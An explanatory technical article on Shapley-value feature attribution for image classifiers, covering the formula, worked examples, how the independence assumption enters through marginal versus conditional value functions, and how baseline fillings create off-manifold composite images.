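# Shapley feature attribution, the independence assumption, and misleading explanations of image models

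## What does a Shapley explanation compute?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in many features (such as a borrower's income and debts, or the pixels of a photograph) and returns a number, such as a price or the probability that the photograph shows a fox. A feature attribution divides that number among the features, giving each a positive or negative share. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this narrower task from explanation in general, which can also use examples or rules.

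Shapley explanations divide a model's prediction among its features using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the theory to the predictions of classifiers. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach the name most people now know it by, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, found more than 29,000 citations of their paper on Google Scholar. Applying the rule requires deciding what the model would output if only some of its features were known, and much of the disagreement about Shapley explanations comes from how people decide this.

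### Features as players

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the payoff v(S) for every group, or coalition, S that the players might form. The problem is to divide the full group's payoff fairly among its members.

In Shapley's solution, the players arrive one at a time, with all orders equally likely. Each player receives the amount his arrival adds to the payoff, averaged over all the orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates the idea with a market for gloves. Suppose two players each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and a pair sells for one dollar. The owner of a right glove adds a dollar only when he arrives after the owner of the left glove and before the other owner of a right glove. That happens in one of the six orders, so he gets about 17 cents. The other owner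 of a right glove gets the same, and the owner of the left glove gets the remaining 67 cents.

To explain a prediction, one puts the features in the place of the players and the prediction in the place of the payoff. A coalition is then a subset of features treated as known, while the rest are treated as absent, and v(S) is the model's output for that coalition. With n features in a set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

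$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature i joins the coalition S. The fraction is the share of all n! feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

### A game with three players

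Take a photograph of an Arctic fox in snow, cut into three parts: the head, the body and the snow. A classifier gives the whole picture a 90 per cent probability of showing an Arctic fox. Suppose that it gives the following probabilities, in per cent, when only some of the parts are known (the numbers are invented):

| None | Head | Body | Snow | Head and body | Head and snow | Body and snow | All three |
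|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 90 |

Three parts can arrive in six orders. Each row below gives the number of percentage points that each part adds on its arrival.

| Order of arrival | Head adds | Body adds | Snow adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, snow | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Head, snow, body | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Body, head, snow | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Body, snow, head | 50 | 10 | 20 |
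| Snow, head, body | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Snow, body, head | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 45 | 10 | 25 |

The body raises the output by 10 points no matter when it is added, so its Shapley value is 10. The head adds 40 points without the snow and 50 with it. The averaging splits the extra 10 points equally between the head and the snow.

The formula gives the same result with fewer terms. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the weights for three players as 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single players, and 1/3 for joining both. For the head, the weighted sum is 40/3 + 40/6 + 50/6 + 50/3 = 45.

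### The four axioms

The Shapley value is appealing because a theorem makes the vague idea of fairness precise. The formula above is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies all of the following conditions.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain, v(N) − v(∅). In the fox picture 45 + 10 + 25 = 80, the distance from 10 to 90.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same share.
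- Dummy player: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: if one adds two games together, the shares add too, and if one multiplies a game by a constant, the shares grow by the same factor.

A Shapley explanation accounts for the difference between a prediction and the model's output when no feature is known, because efficiency requires the Shapley values to sum to that difference. Aas and colleagues take the output with no features known to be the model's average prediction. In their example, a model predicts the probability that a person will crash his car, and the Shapley values of his features sum to the difference between his predicted probability and the average over everyone with a driving licence. Linearity is useful for models built out of other models. If a forecaster averages the outputs of two models and fills in absent features the same way for both,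 each feature's attribution in the combined forecast is the average of its attributions in the two models.

Other lists of axioms lead to the same formula. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes a result by the economist H. Peyton Young, who replaced the dummy-player and additivity axioms with one requirement, that a player's share depend only on what he adds to each coalition. Lundberg and Lee adapted Young's theorem to machine learning and claimed that symmetry was redundant in their version. Van Batenburg disproves this with a two-player game in which each player alone earns 1 and both together earn 3. A rule that divides the total according to a fixed order of departure gives one player 2 and the other 1. This rule satisfies every condition on Lundberg and Lee's list but treats two identical players differently, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them 1.5. Their proof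 therefore has a gap, but the conditions do lead to the Shapley formula once symmetry is added back.

### Why the computation needs sampling

A random order is equally likely to put feature i in any of the n positions, so the number of features before it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight of a coalition as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of that size that leave out feature i. The coalitions of each size therefore have a total weight of 1/n, which is the probability that exactly that many features come before i.

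For pictures, the model's outputs for mostly empty images therefore count for as much as its outputs for nearly complete ones. If we cut a photograph into 16 patches and compute the Shapley value of one, the single coalition in which no other patch is known has a weight of 1/16, the same as the combined weight of the 6,435 coalitions in which seven other patches are known. Half of the total weight falls on coalitions with at most seven known patches, so at least half of the picture is absent in those comparisons even after the new patch is added.

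With n features there are 2^n coalitions, since each feature is either in or out. That makes 8 for three features, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about ten features, beyond which one has to sample. The direct method is to draw random orders of the features, add the features one by one in each order, and average each feature's contribution.

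Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses regression instead. It fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature to the outputs v(S). Each coalition of s features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s, except that the fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. The coefficients equal the Shapley values if the model is fitted to all coalitions, and approximate them if it is fitted to a sample.

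Such estimates can be accurate. Fumagalli and colleagues tested several methods on a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, with 16 players. They used 1,705 evaluations, under 3 per cent of the 65,536 coalitions. Averaging over random orders gave a mean squared error of 0.00012, while LeverageSHAP, an improved variant of Kernel SHAP, gave 0.000035. These errors measure the distance from the exact Shapley values of the same value function. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to those values, but it does not correct a poorly chosen value function.

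### From a picture to a saliency map

To treat an image as a game, one first decides what the players are. Single pixels would give the finest detail, but a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so the number of coalitions has 19,729 digits. Most practitioners instead group neighbouring pixels into segments, which much of the literature calls superpixels, and count each segment as one feature. Van Batenburg cuts a picture of that size into four square segments, which gives 16 coalitions. For each coalition, he keeps the segments in it and paints the others black. The model's outputs for these pictures are the values v(S), which are all the Shapley formula needs from the model.

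Colouring each segment according to its Shapley value produces a saliency map, often with red for segments that raise the output and blue for those that lower it. An animal classifier returns a score for each kind of animal, so each kind has its own map. The same patch of snow may raise the score for "Arctic fox" and lower it for "red fox". All pixels in a segment share one colour, even if the model uses only a few of them.

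In the fox example, the head would be the deepest red, followed by the snow, with the body much paler. A developer might conclude from this that the classifier relies more on the background than on most of the animal, and might look for training pictures of foxes on grass. People make saliency maps to draw such conclusions, but this conclusion depends on eight numbers that the example assumed.

### What the axioms leave open

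In the glove market, v(S) is fixed by whether the coalition has a pair to sell. A trained model has no such fixed value for a subset of its features. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel and, as Lundberg and Lee observe, most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. Painting a segment black does not make it missing, because the model processes black like any other colour. Someone has to choose what replaces the absent features, and that choice defines v(S).

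*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes methods of this kind by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure (such as the probability of the correct class or the model's error), and how to summarise each feature's effect. The Shapley axioms determine only the third choice. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

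The fox picture shows how much can depend on it. Suppose that the first table came from painting absent parts black, and that the developer now fills them from a blurred copy of the photograph instead. The blurred copy still has a white ground, so the classifier might output 30 per cent with all the parts absent. Suppose also that the head then adds 40 points, the body 10 and the snow 10, regardless of the order in which they are added. The Shapley values are then 40, 10 and 10. The snow's value has fallen from 25 points to 10, the same as the body's, so there is much less support for the suspicion about the background. The photograph and the classifier have not changed, and both sets of values satisfy all four axioms.

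Real attribution methods also differ considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean they ranked the features identically). The choice of v(S) cannot account for all of this disagreement, since the methods differ in other ways too, but applying the Shapley formula more carefully does not remove it.

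Researchers define v(S) in several competing ways. Some replace the absent features with fixed values, while others draw values from real data, with or without taking the known features into account. The axioms allow all of these definitions and do not require the features to be independent. Any independence assumption comes from how someone chooses to compute v(S).

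## Where does feature independence enter the calculation?

The independence assumption often attributed to Shapley values comes from the computation of v(S), not from Shapley's formula. The abstract of *Causal Shapley Values*, a 2020 conference paper, describes the values as matching a user's intuition when features are independent and as possibly counterintuitive when they are not, which is a fair warning about most software.

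Aas and colleagues separate the regression in Kernel SHAP from the procedure that estimates the payoffs v(S). The independence assumption appears only in the estimation, so one can replace that procedure and keep the regression.

Two features are independent if learning the value of one gives no information about the other. Independence is a property of the data, not of how the model combines the features. For example, a model can multiply two independent features or add two strongly correlated ones.

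### From a conditional expectation to a single input

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as an average and then simplify it, in equations 9 to 12 of their paper. Let x be the input whose prediction we want to explain, X a random data point, and S̄ the set of absent features. In this notation their chain is

$$\begin{aligned}
v(S)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
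&\approx\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]&&\text{(assuming independent features)}\\
&\approx f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr)&&\text{(assuming a linear model as well)}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a model estimates lung capacity from age, height and weight, and we want to explain its output for a six-year-old girl. Consider the coalition in which only her age is known.

The first line is the model's average output for six-year-olds. The second line is the same quantity written out: age stays at six, while height and weight vary as they do among six-year-olds. This is the conditional value function. Lee (2022), who co-wrote the SHAP paper, explains in her course slides that it can be calculated by fixing the known features, computing a prediction for every possible set of values of the others, and averaging the predictions, weighted by the conditional probability of those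 values.

Using the conditional expectation is a choice. Lundberg and Lee use it as a substitute for the output of a model that could accept incomplete inputs. Aas and colleagues also justify it statistically, because it is the estimate of f(x) that minimises the expected squared error given only the known features.

The third line takes heights and weights from the whole population, so most of the resulting inputs describe a six-year-old with an adult's body. Each input is a splice, which combines the known features of one data point with the absent features of another. The marginal value function is the average output over all these splices. This step would be exact if age were independent of height and weight, because six-year-olds would then have the same distribution of heights and weights as everyone else.

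The last line evaluates the model on only one input, a six-year-old with the population's average height and weight. This is exact for a linear model because its average output equals its output for the average input. For other models, the two can differ considerably. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, a model that squares it has an average output of 1 but outputs 0 at the mean.

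### What marginal sampling preserves

Kernel SHAP estimates the marginal value function from K rows of the training data:

$$v(S)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x_S,\,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Each term takes all the absent features from the same row. If that row belongs to a man who is 185 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, the girl gets both his height and his weight. These two values fit each other, but they are chosen without regard to her age.

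Someone who believed that all the features were independent could take the height from one person and the weight from another, instead of taking both from the same person. The experiments in *Explaining by Removing* treat these as separate ways of removing features. Sampling from the joint marginal distribution draws the absent features together, while sampling from the product of marginals draws each one separately.

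Sampling whole rows of data and sampling each feature separately can give very different payoffs. Suppose a model multiplies two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When neither feature is known, the average output is 0.8 with whole rows and 0 with separate draws.

The conditional value function also gives 0.8 here, because there are no known features to condition on. The marginal and conditional rules always give the same value for the empty coalition, and they give the same value for the full coalition because no features are absent. By the efficiency axiom, their Shapley values therefore have the same sum, and only the division of that sum among the features can differ. The open-source library SHAP checks by default that its attributions for tree models add up to the model's output, but this check cannot distinguish between the two rules.

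### When the marginal and conditional rules agree

The marginal and conditional value functions agree on a coalition S if its known features are independent of the absent ones. To prove this, let u stand for possible values of the absent features. Independence means that the joint density p(x_S, u) equals p(x_S)p(u), so the conditional density is

$$p(u\mid x_S)=\frac{p(x_S,u)}{p(x_S)}=\frac{p(x_S)\,p(u)}{p(x_S)}=p(u)$$

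Substituting this into the conditional expectation gives

$$\int f(x_S,u)\,p(u\mid x_S)\,du=\int f(x_S,u)\,p(u)\,du$$

The left side is the conditional value function and the right side is the marginal one. For discrete features, sums replace the integrals. If the condition holds for every coalition, both functions give the same payoffs and therefore the same Shapley values. The proof holds for any model, however nonlinear.

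The condition holds for every coalition only if the features are mutually independent, and pairwise independence is not enough. Suppose two features record tosses of a fair coin and a third records whether the tosses match. Any two of these features are independent, but the two tosses together determine the third feature. When the coalition contains both tosses, marginal sampling therefore gives the third feature an impossible value half the time.

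For some models, a weaker condition than independence is enough. For a linear model, the rules agree as long as the known features do not change the expected values of the absent ones.

### An example with two features

Suppose we want to explain why the model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 3 for the input (1, 1). Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.8.

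Because the model is linear, the marginal rule can replace an absent feature with its overall mean, 0. The conditional rule uses the absent feature's mean given the known feature, which for standard normal features is the correlation times the known value. If x₁ is 1, the expected value of x₂ is 0.8, and vice versa.

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
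| x₁ only | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 |
| x₂ only | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Averaged over the two orders of arrival, the marginal values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(3-1)=2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(3-2)=1$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2.8-0)+\tfrac12(3-2.6)=1.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2.6-0)+\tfrac12(3-2.8)=1.4$$

Under the marginal rule, x₁ receives twice as much as x₂, in line with the coefficients. Under the conditional rule, they receive almost the same amount. When x₂ is added first, it contributes 1 through its own term and another 1.6 because it raises the expected value of x₁. x₁ then adds only 0.4.

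For a correlation of ρ, the conditional values for this input are 2 − ρ/2 and 1 + ρ/2. They equal the marginal values when ρ is 0, and both are 1.5 when ρ is 1. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a simulation with three features. The coefficients were 1, 2 and 3, and the input was 1 for each feature. With independent features, the conditional values matched the marginal values of 1, 2 and 3. When features were correlated, the credit was split between them.

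The conditional rule can also move the shares further apart. For the input (1, 0), our model's marginal values are 2 and 0, while the conditional values are 2.4 and −0.4. Once we know that x₁ is 1, we expect x₂ to be 0.8, so learning that it is 0 lowers the prediction.

Lundberg and Lee assume independent features to derive a general formula for linear models, in which each feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues observe that the marginal value function gives the same formula even when the features are correlated. The attributions 2 and 1 are therefore the exact marginal values, but they are inaccurate estimates of the conditional values.

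### What a fixed baseline assumes

Many explanations of images instead replace the absent features with a fixed baseline b, such as a black image, so that v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄). This value function involves no probability distribution, so it requires no independence assumption. Its Shapley values divide the difference between f(x) and f(b) among the features, and anyone who wants only that comparison needs no further assumption.

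We need assumptions when we interpret v(S) as the expected output given the known features. According to Lundberg and Lee's chain, this interpretation is correct if the features are independent, the model is linear and the baseline is the mean of the data. A black baseline meets the last condition only if the average image is black. In the two-feature example, the mean baseline of (0, 0) gives the marginal values of 2 and 1, while a baseline of (−1, −1) gives 4 and 2.

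The marginal value function is the average of the baseline value functions obtained by using each row of the data as a baseline. By the linearity axiom, the marginal Shapley values are then the average of the Shapley values for the individual baselines. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) conclude that using a single average baseline is not the right way to obtain marginal values for a nonlinear model. The 2017 version of Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks, had used such a baseline.

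Chen, Lundberg and Lee also compared baselines on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. An all-black baseline gave dark pixels little attribution, while averaging over 1,000 random training images gave them much more. A black pixel doesn't change when it is replaced with black, so its Shapley value must be zero. The researchers judged by eye that the dark pixels were important, but the black baseline would have hidden any importance they had. Averaging over many images removes this colour bias, though each input still combines two unrelated photographs.

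### Why practice took the shortcut

The conditional value function requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. Aas and colleagues write that this distribution is seldom known. Ten features form 1,022 coalitions that are neither empty nor full, and each needs its own conditional distribution, evaluated at the input's values.

One way to estimate these distributions is to average the model's output over all rows in the data that share the known values. If the measurements are precise, the input itself may be the only such row. Every coalition with at least one known feature then has the payoff f(x), so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every feature the same Shapley value, which makes the explanation uninformative. Researchers have since developed better estimators, but these need more computation or assumptions of their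 own. The marginal rule needs only a sample of the data and the ability to run the model.

The shortcut is older than SHAP. Lundberg and Lee describe an earlier method, Shapley regression values, which Lipovetsky and Conklin published in 2001 for linear models with correlated features. It trains a separate model on every subset of the features, so no model has to make a prediction with a feature missing. Ten features can require about a thousand models, and the explanation describes all of these models instead of the one in use.

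Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided the retraining by keeping the original model and averaging its outputs over values of the absent features sampled from the training data. Lundberg and Lee trace this method to a 2014 paper. Datta, Sen and Zick independently proposed a nearly identical sampling procedure in 2016, as part of a framework called Quantitative Input Influence. Lundberg and Lee cite both papers, along with the attribution methods LIME and DeepLIFT, where they assume feature independence.

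Some researchers assume feature independence so that they can use the marginal expectation as an approximation to the conditional expectation. Others prefer the marginal expectation because they think an explanation should show how the model responds to its inputs, regardless of correlations in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues list Datta and his co-authors in this second group.

### What current software does

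The most widely used tools mostly follow the marginal rule or use a baseline, according to their documentation.

| Tool | What replaces absent features | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Values from a background dataset, or one reference row | Marginal, or baseline |
| Tree SHAP with background data | Values from the background dataset | Marginal |
| Tree SHAP without background data | Proportions of training examples on each branch | Between marginal and conditional |
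| Deep SHAP | Values from background samples | Marginal (approximately) |
| Gradient SHAP | Mixtures of the input and background samples | A relative of the marginal rule |
| SHAP's image masker | A fixed array, a blur or inpainting | One filling for each coalition |

In Kernel SHAP, the user's choice of background data determines how the method fills in absent features. SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests either a single reference value, which amounts to a baseline, or a summary of the data by clustering. The library's sampling explainer, whose documentation page cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper, fills in absent features the same way and suits larger background datasets. ModelOriented, which publishes a version of Kernel SHAP for R, typically uses 50 to 500 background rows. For images of handwritten digits,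 its documentation allows a single row with every pixel off.

Tree SHAP explains models built from decision trees and has two main settings. The "interventional" setting uses background data and applies the marginal rule. The "tree_path_dependent" setting needs no background data. When the tree splits on an absent feature, this setting follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went down each. Since version 0.47, the SHAP library has defaulted to the interventional setting if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent one otherwise. Another library, shapiq, offers both settings and defaults to the path-dependent one.

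The path-dependent setting captures only some of the dependence between features. Suppose that a tree for lung capacity splits first on age and then on height. If only the girl's age is known, she goes down the children's branch, and the counts at the next split reflect the heights of children, much as the conditional rule requires. If the tree splits on height first, the counts at that split come from people of all ages, even though her age is known. Two trees that make the same predictions can therefore give different attributions because they split in a different order. Aas and colleagues found in simulations that Tree SHAP's estimates of the conditional values could be very inaccurate when features were dependent.

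The word "interventional" can be confusing because papers use it for different value functions. In causal inference, intervening on a feature means setting its value rather than observing it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee define their interventional values under a flat causal graph, in which no feature influences another. Setting the girl's age to six then does not change the distribution of heights, which is the marginal rule. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also calls its values interventional but uses knowledge of the real causal structure of the data. If age influences height in that structure, setting the age also changes the distribution of heights, and the result is no longer the marginal value function.

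Deep SHAP now averages over many background samples instead of using only their mean. The SHAP documentation describes this as approximating conditional expectations, but the samples do not depend on which features of the input are known, so in practice the method approximates the marginal rule. According to the documentation, 100 samples give a good estimate and 1,000 give a very good one. This is an estimate of the average over the background data, and more samples do not bring it closer to the conditional expectation.

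Gradient SHAP draws a random background sample, picks a random point on the line between it and the input, and measures how sensitive the output is to each feature at that point. According to the SHAP documentation, the method builds on Aumann–Shapley values, which extend Shapley values to games with infinitely many players. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, has its own version, which is documented as assuming independent features and a linear explanation model.

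SHAP's image masker hides regions of a picture by replacing them with fixed pixels, blurring them or inpainting them. A blurred region still contains some information about the hidden pixels. Inpainting extends the surrounding picture into the gap, so the filling depends on the known pixels, as it would under the conditional rule. However, it produces only one filling for each coalition, while the conditional value function averages the model's output over all the fillings that the data make plausible. For a nonlinear image classifier, the output for one plausible picture can be far from that average.

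## What inputs does the method build from an image?

The classifier receives a complete picture for every coalition. The known regions keep their original pixels. The marginal rule fills the rest from another image, and the baseline rule fills it with a stand-in such as black. A photograph with 16 segments has 65,536 coalitions, and only the full one is certain to reproduce the original. Nearly all the others produce composites unlike any real photograph.

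### The data manifold

Real images make up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements. Anyone who chose the colour of each pixel at random would almost always get speckle. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, describe this mathematically. Suppose that d hidden causes z₁, …, z_d produce the n pixels of an image. Each pixel is then a function of the causes and a little noise ε:

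$$x_i=g_i(z_1,\dots,z_d;\,\epsilon_i)\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

If the noise is negligible, there are only d independent ways to change a real image slightly and still have a real image, because one has to change the causes. The images therefore lie on a d-dimensional surface in the n-dimensional space of pixel values. This surface is the data manifold. It obeys n − d constraints:

$$\Psi_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0\qquad k=1,\dots,n-d$$

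Five numbers determine a 100-by-100-pixel drawing of a plain disc on a plain background: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, radius and brightness, and the background's brightness. The 10,000 pixels therefore satisfy 9,995 constraints. If we join the left half of one such drawing to the right half of another, the background usually changes brightness at the seam, and a disc may be cut off there. The combined image is then not a drawing of this kind, even though each half comes from one.

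The marginal rule joins pixels this way whether or not they fit together, which is why Frye and colleagues call it off-manifold. The conditional rule uses only fillings compatible with the known pixels. *RelShap* (2026) points out that a splice can still lie on the manifold by coincidence. With the drawings, this happens if both grounds are equally bright and both discs lie entirely in the left half.

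Nobody can list the hidden causes of a photograph, and noise makes the constraints approximate, so whether a photograph-like image lies on the manifold is a matter of degree. But there are surely far fewer causes than pixels, so most of the constraints remain.

### Spliced digits

Frye and colleagues illustrate the problem with MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In their version, every pixel is either on or off. They show one digit, a coalition of its pixels, and five splices that complete the coalition with pixels from randomly chosen images.

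Suppose we splice an image of a 3 with an image of a 7. Pixels in the coalition keep their values from the 3, and the rest take their values from the 7. If the coalition is a random half of the pixels, about half of each digit's stroke survives, producing two speckled digits on top of each other. Every pixel still has a permitted value, so checking pixels individually would not reveal a problem.

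Frye and colleagues also trained a generative model, which learns to produce new examples, on these digits. Its best version had 16 hidden variables, the largest number they tried. If we take 16 as the number of causes, there are 768 constraints on the 784 pixels. This count is rough, because the model is imperfect and pixels that take only two values cannot form a smooth surface.

### Why the number of pixels matters

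A toy image shows how quickly the chance of a consistent splice falls as pixels are added. It consists of m independent pairs of pixels. The two pixels in each pair are either both black or both white, with equal probability. The image thus has 2m pixels, m hidden causes and m constraints.

Since the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, we can draw coalitions by picking a number p at random between 0 and 1 and then making each pixel known with probability p. The probability that exactly k of n pixels are known is then

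$$\int_0^1\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which is the same for every k. All the absent pixels come from one randomly chosen donor image.

A pair can break only if one of its pixels is known and the other is absent, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The donor then supplies the wrong colour half the time. Each pair therefore breaks with probability p(1 − p), and the probability that none of them does is

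$$P(m)=\int_0^1\bigl(1-p(1-p)\bigr)^m\,dp$$

| Pairs | Pixels | Probability that the splice is a possible image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 392 | 784 | 0.005 |

With as many pixels as an MNIST digit, only about one in 200 of the images the method builds is possible. About half of these possible images involve no splicing, because they come from the empty coalition, which gives the donor image, or the full coalition, which gives the original. Those two coalitions have a combined probability of 2/785, or about 0.0025. In more than nine tenths of the possible images, at most three pixels are known or at most three are absent. If we instead fix p at one half, the probability of a possible image is (3/4)³⁹², or about 10⁻⁴⁹.

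Using more donors does not solve the problem. If a coalition splits 20 pairs, only about one donor in a million fits all the known pixels. The conditional rule would average over only the donors that fit, whereas the marginal rule averages over every donor.

A pixel in a photograph depends on many others and has far more than two possible colours, so an exact match with a donor is much rarer than in the toy image. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph need not be identical, and one slightly wrong pixel does not make the image unrealistic. The calculation therefore shows how the chance of a perfect splice shrinks, but not how odd a typical splice looks.

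Averaged over all toy images, a black baseline gives the same probabilities as a random donor, because the known pixel in a split pair is white half the time. A grey baseline does worse because toy images have no grey pixels, so only the full coalition gives a possible image.

### What goes into the gaps

Each common filling preserves some properties of real images and breaks others.

| Filling | What it preserves | What it breaks |
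|---|---|---|
| Part of another image | Natural colours and textures | Objects, edges and lighting continue from one region to the next |
| Black or white | Little | Large areas are seldom perfectly uniform or at the end of the brightness scale |
| Grey or the dataset's mean colour | Typical brightness | Surfaces have texture and shading |
| The segment's own mean colour | Local colour | Surfaces have texture and shading |
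| Blurred copy | Coarse shapes and colours | Neighbouring parts of an object are usually about equally sharp |
| Random noise | Little | Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours |
| Shuffled pixels | The exact set of colours | Colours form coherent shapes |
| Simple inpainting | Continuity at the edge of the gap | Large areas contain objects and detail of their own |

Even a plain colour requires care. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which explains a classifier by hiding regions that show a particular concept, uses seven fillings. One is the mean colour of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This colour is a slightly warm grey, with red, green and blue values of 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. For many networks, software subtracts the mean colour from each image before the network receives it. Setting pixels to zero makes them grey if it is done after this subtraction and black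 if it is done before.

LIME, another attribution method, also hides segments. *Explaining by Removing* gives grey as an example of its filling for images, while *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes the default as the segment's own mean colour. Filling a patch of clear sky with grey removes the sky, but filling it with its mean colour leaves an almost identical blue, so the segment treated as absent is still effectively present.

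Blurring raises a similar problem. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) argues that blurring is better than setting pixels to zero because zeros create artificial discontinuities, whereas blur preserves natural image statistics. This is a fair point about the edges, but blur also removes fine detail, and a photograph of a fox rarely has one blurred square surrounded by sharp fur.

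A wider blur hides more of the image. *DeepRed* (2026), which estimates the distances of galaxies from their images, blurs absent patches with a kernel of 5 by 5 pixels. This mixes each pixel only with those up to two pixels away, so larger structures stay visible. *Hide and Seek* uses a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, which removes far more. It also uses blurred random noise as a filling, which gives a smooth patch that contains nothing from the original.

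The SHAP library's image example uses an inpainting algorithm that Alexandru Telea published in 2004. Shapley calculations often leave large holes to fill. According to the glossary of Ultralytics, a company that makes image-recognition software, classical methods like Telea's work well on scratches and dust but leave a smear in large holes.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) looked for a filling that removes information while keeping the picture close to the training images. They tested eleven, including noise, plain colours and shuffled pixels. Other fillings scrambled the waves that a Fourier transform splits a picture into. None met both conditions. In general, fillings that removed more of the evidence for a class also moved the picture further from the training images, measured in the network's internal representation.

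Picard and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance rather than in random coalitions, so their ranking of the fillings may not carry over to Shapley values. But the trade-off applies to both ways of removing pixels, because a filling that ignores its surroundings is likely to clash with them, while one that follows its surroundings tends to restore some of what was removed.

### What recent studies use

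*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists black images, noise and sometimes blurred images as the usual baselines for attribution in general. Recent work on Shapley values still uses fixed colours. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, define v(S) for image classifiers by replacing all absent pixels with a fixed baseline. For models that answer questions about videos, Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, treat each frame as a feature and set every pixel of an absent frame to zero. With 180 frames, the most they used, a typical coalition produces a clip that repeatedly cuts to blank frames.

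*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) replaces the usual segments with connected dark or bright shapes, such as a clock face and its hands. Absent shapes become a constant mid-grey. Pixels outside all the shapes keep their original values, even in the empty coalition. Shapes can also lie inside one another, and a pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is present. If the clock face is present, its hands remain visible even when they count as absent.

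A fixed value can be realistic in one part of an image and unrealistic in another. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) explains models that outline organs in CT scans. It sets absent regions to −1024 on the Hounsfield scale, the value for air. This value is normal outside the body, but inside the liver it creates an air-filled hole. The paper acknowledges that such inputs may be unlike the training data, but uses the value anyway because it gives removal a clear definition.

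*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME, hides parts of scanned pages with a chosen reference colour. White would often be a plausible choice, since blank paper is white. Most photographs have no such blank, because there is always something behind the object.

To compute Shapley values for a network that estimates the distances of galaxies, *Mantis Shrimp* (2025) subtracts the central galaxy's light from an astronomical image and leaves the surrounding sky. The result is much closer to a real image than a grey square would be. However, the paper reports that some structure remains at the centre and that the method does not account for overlapping sources.

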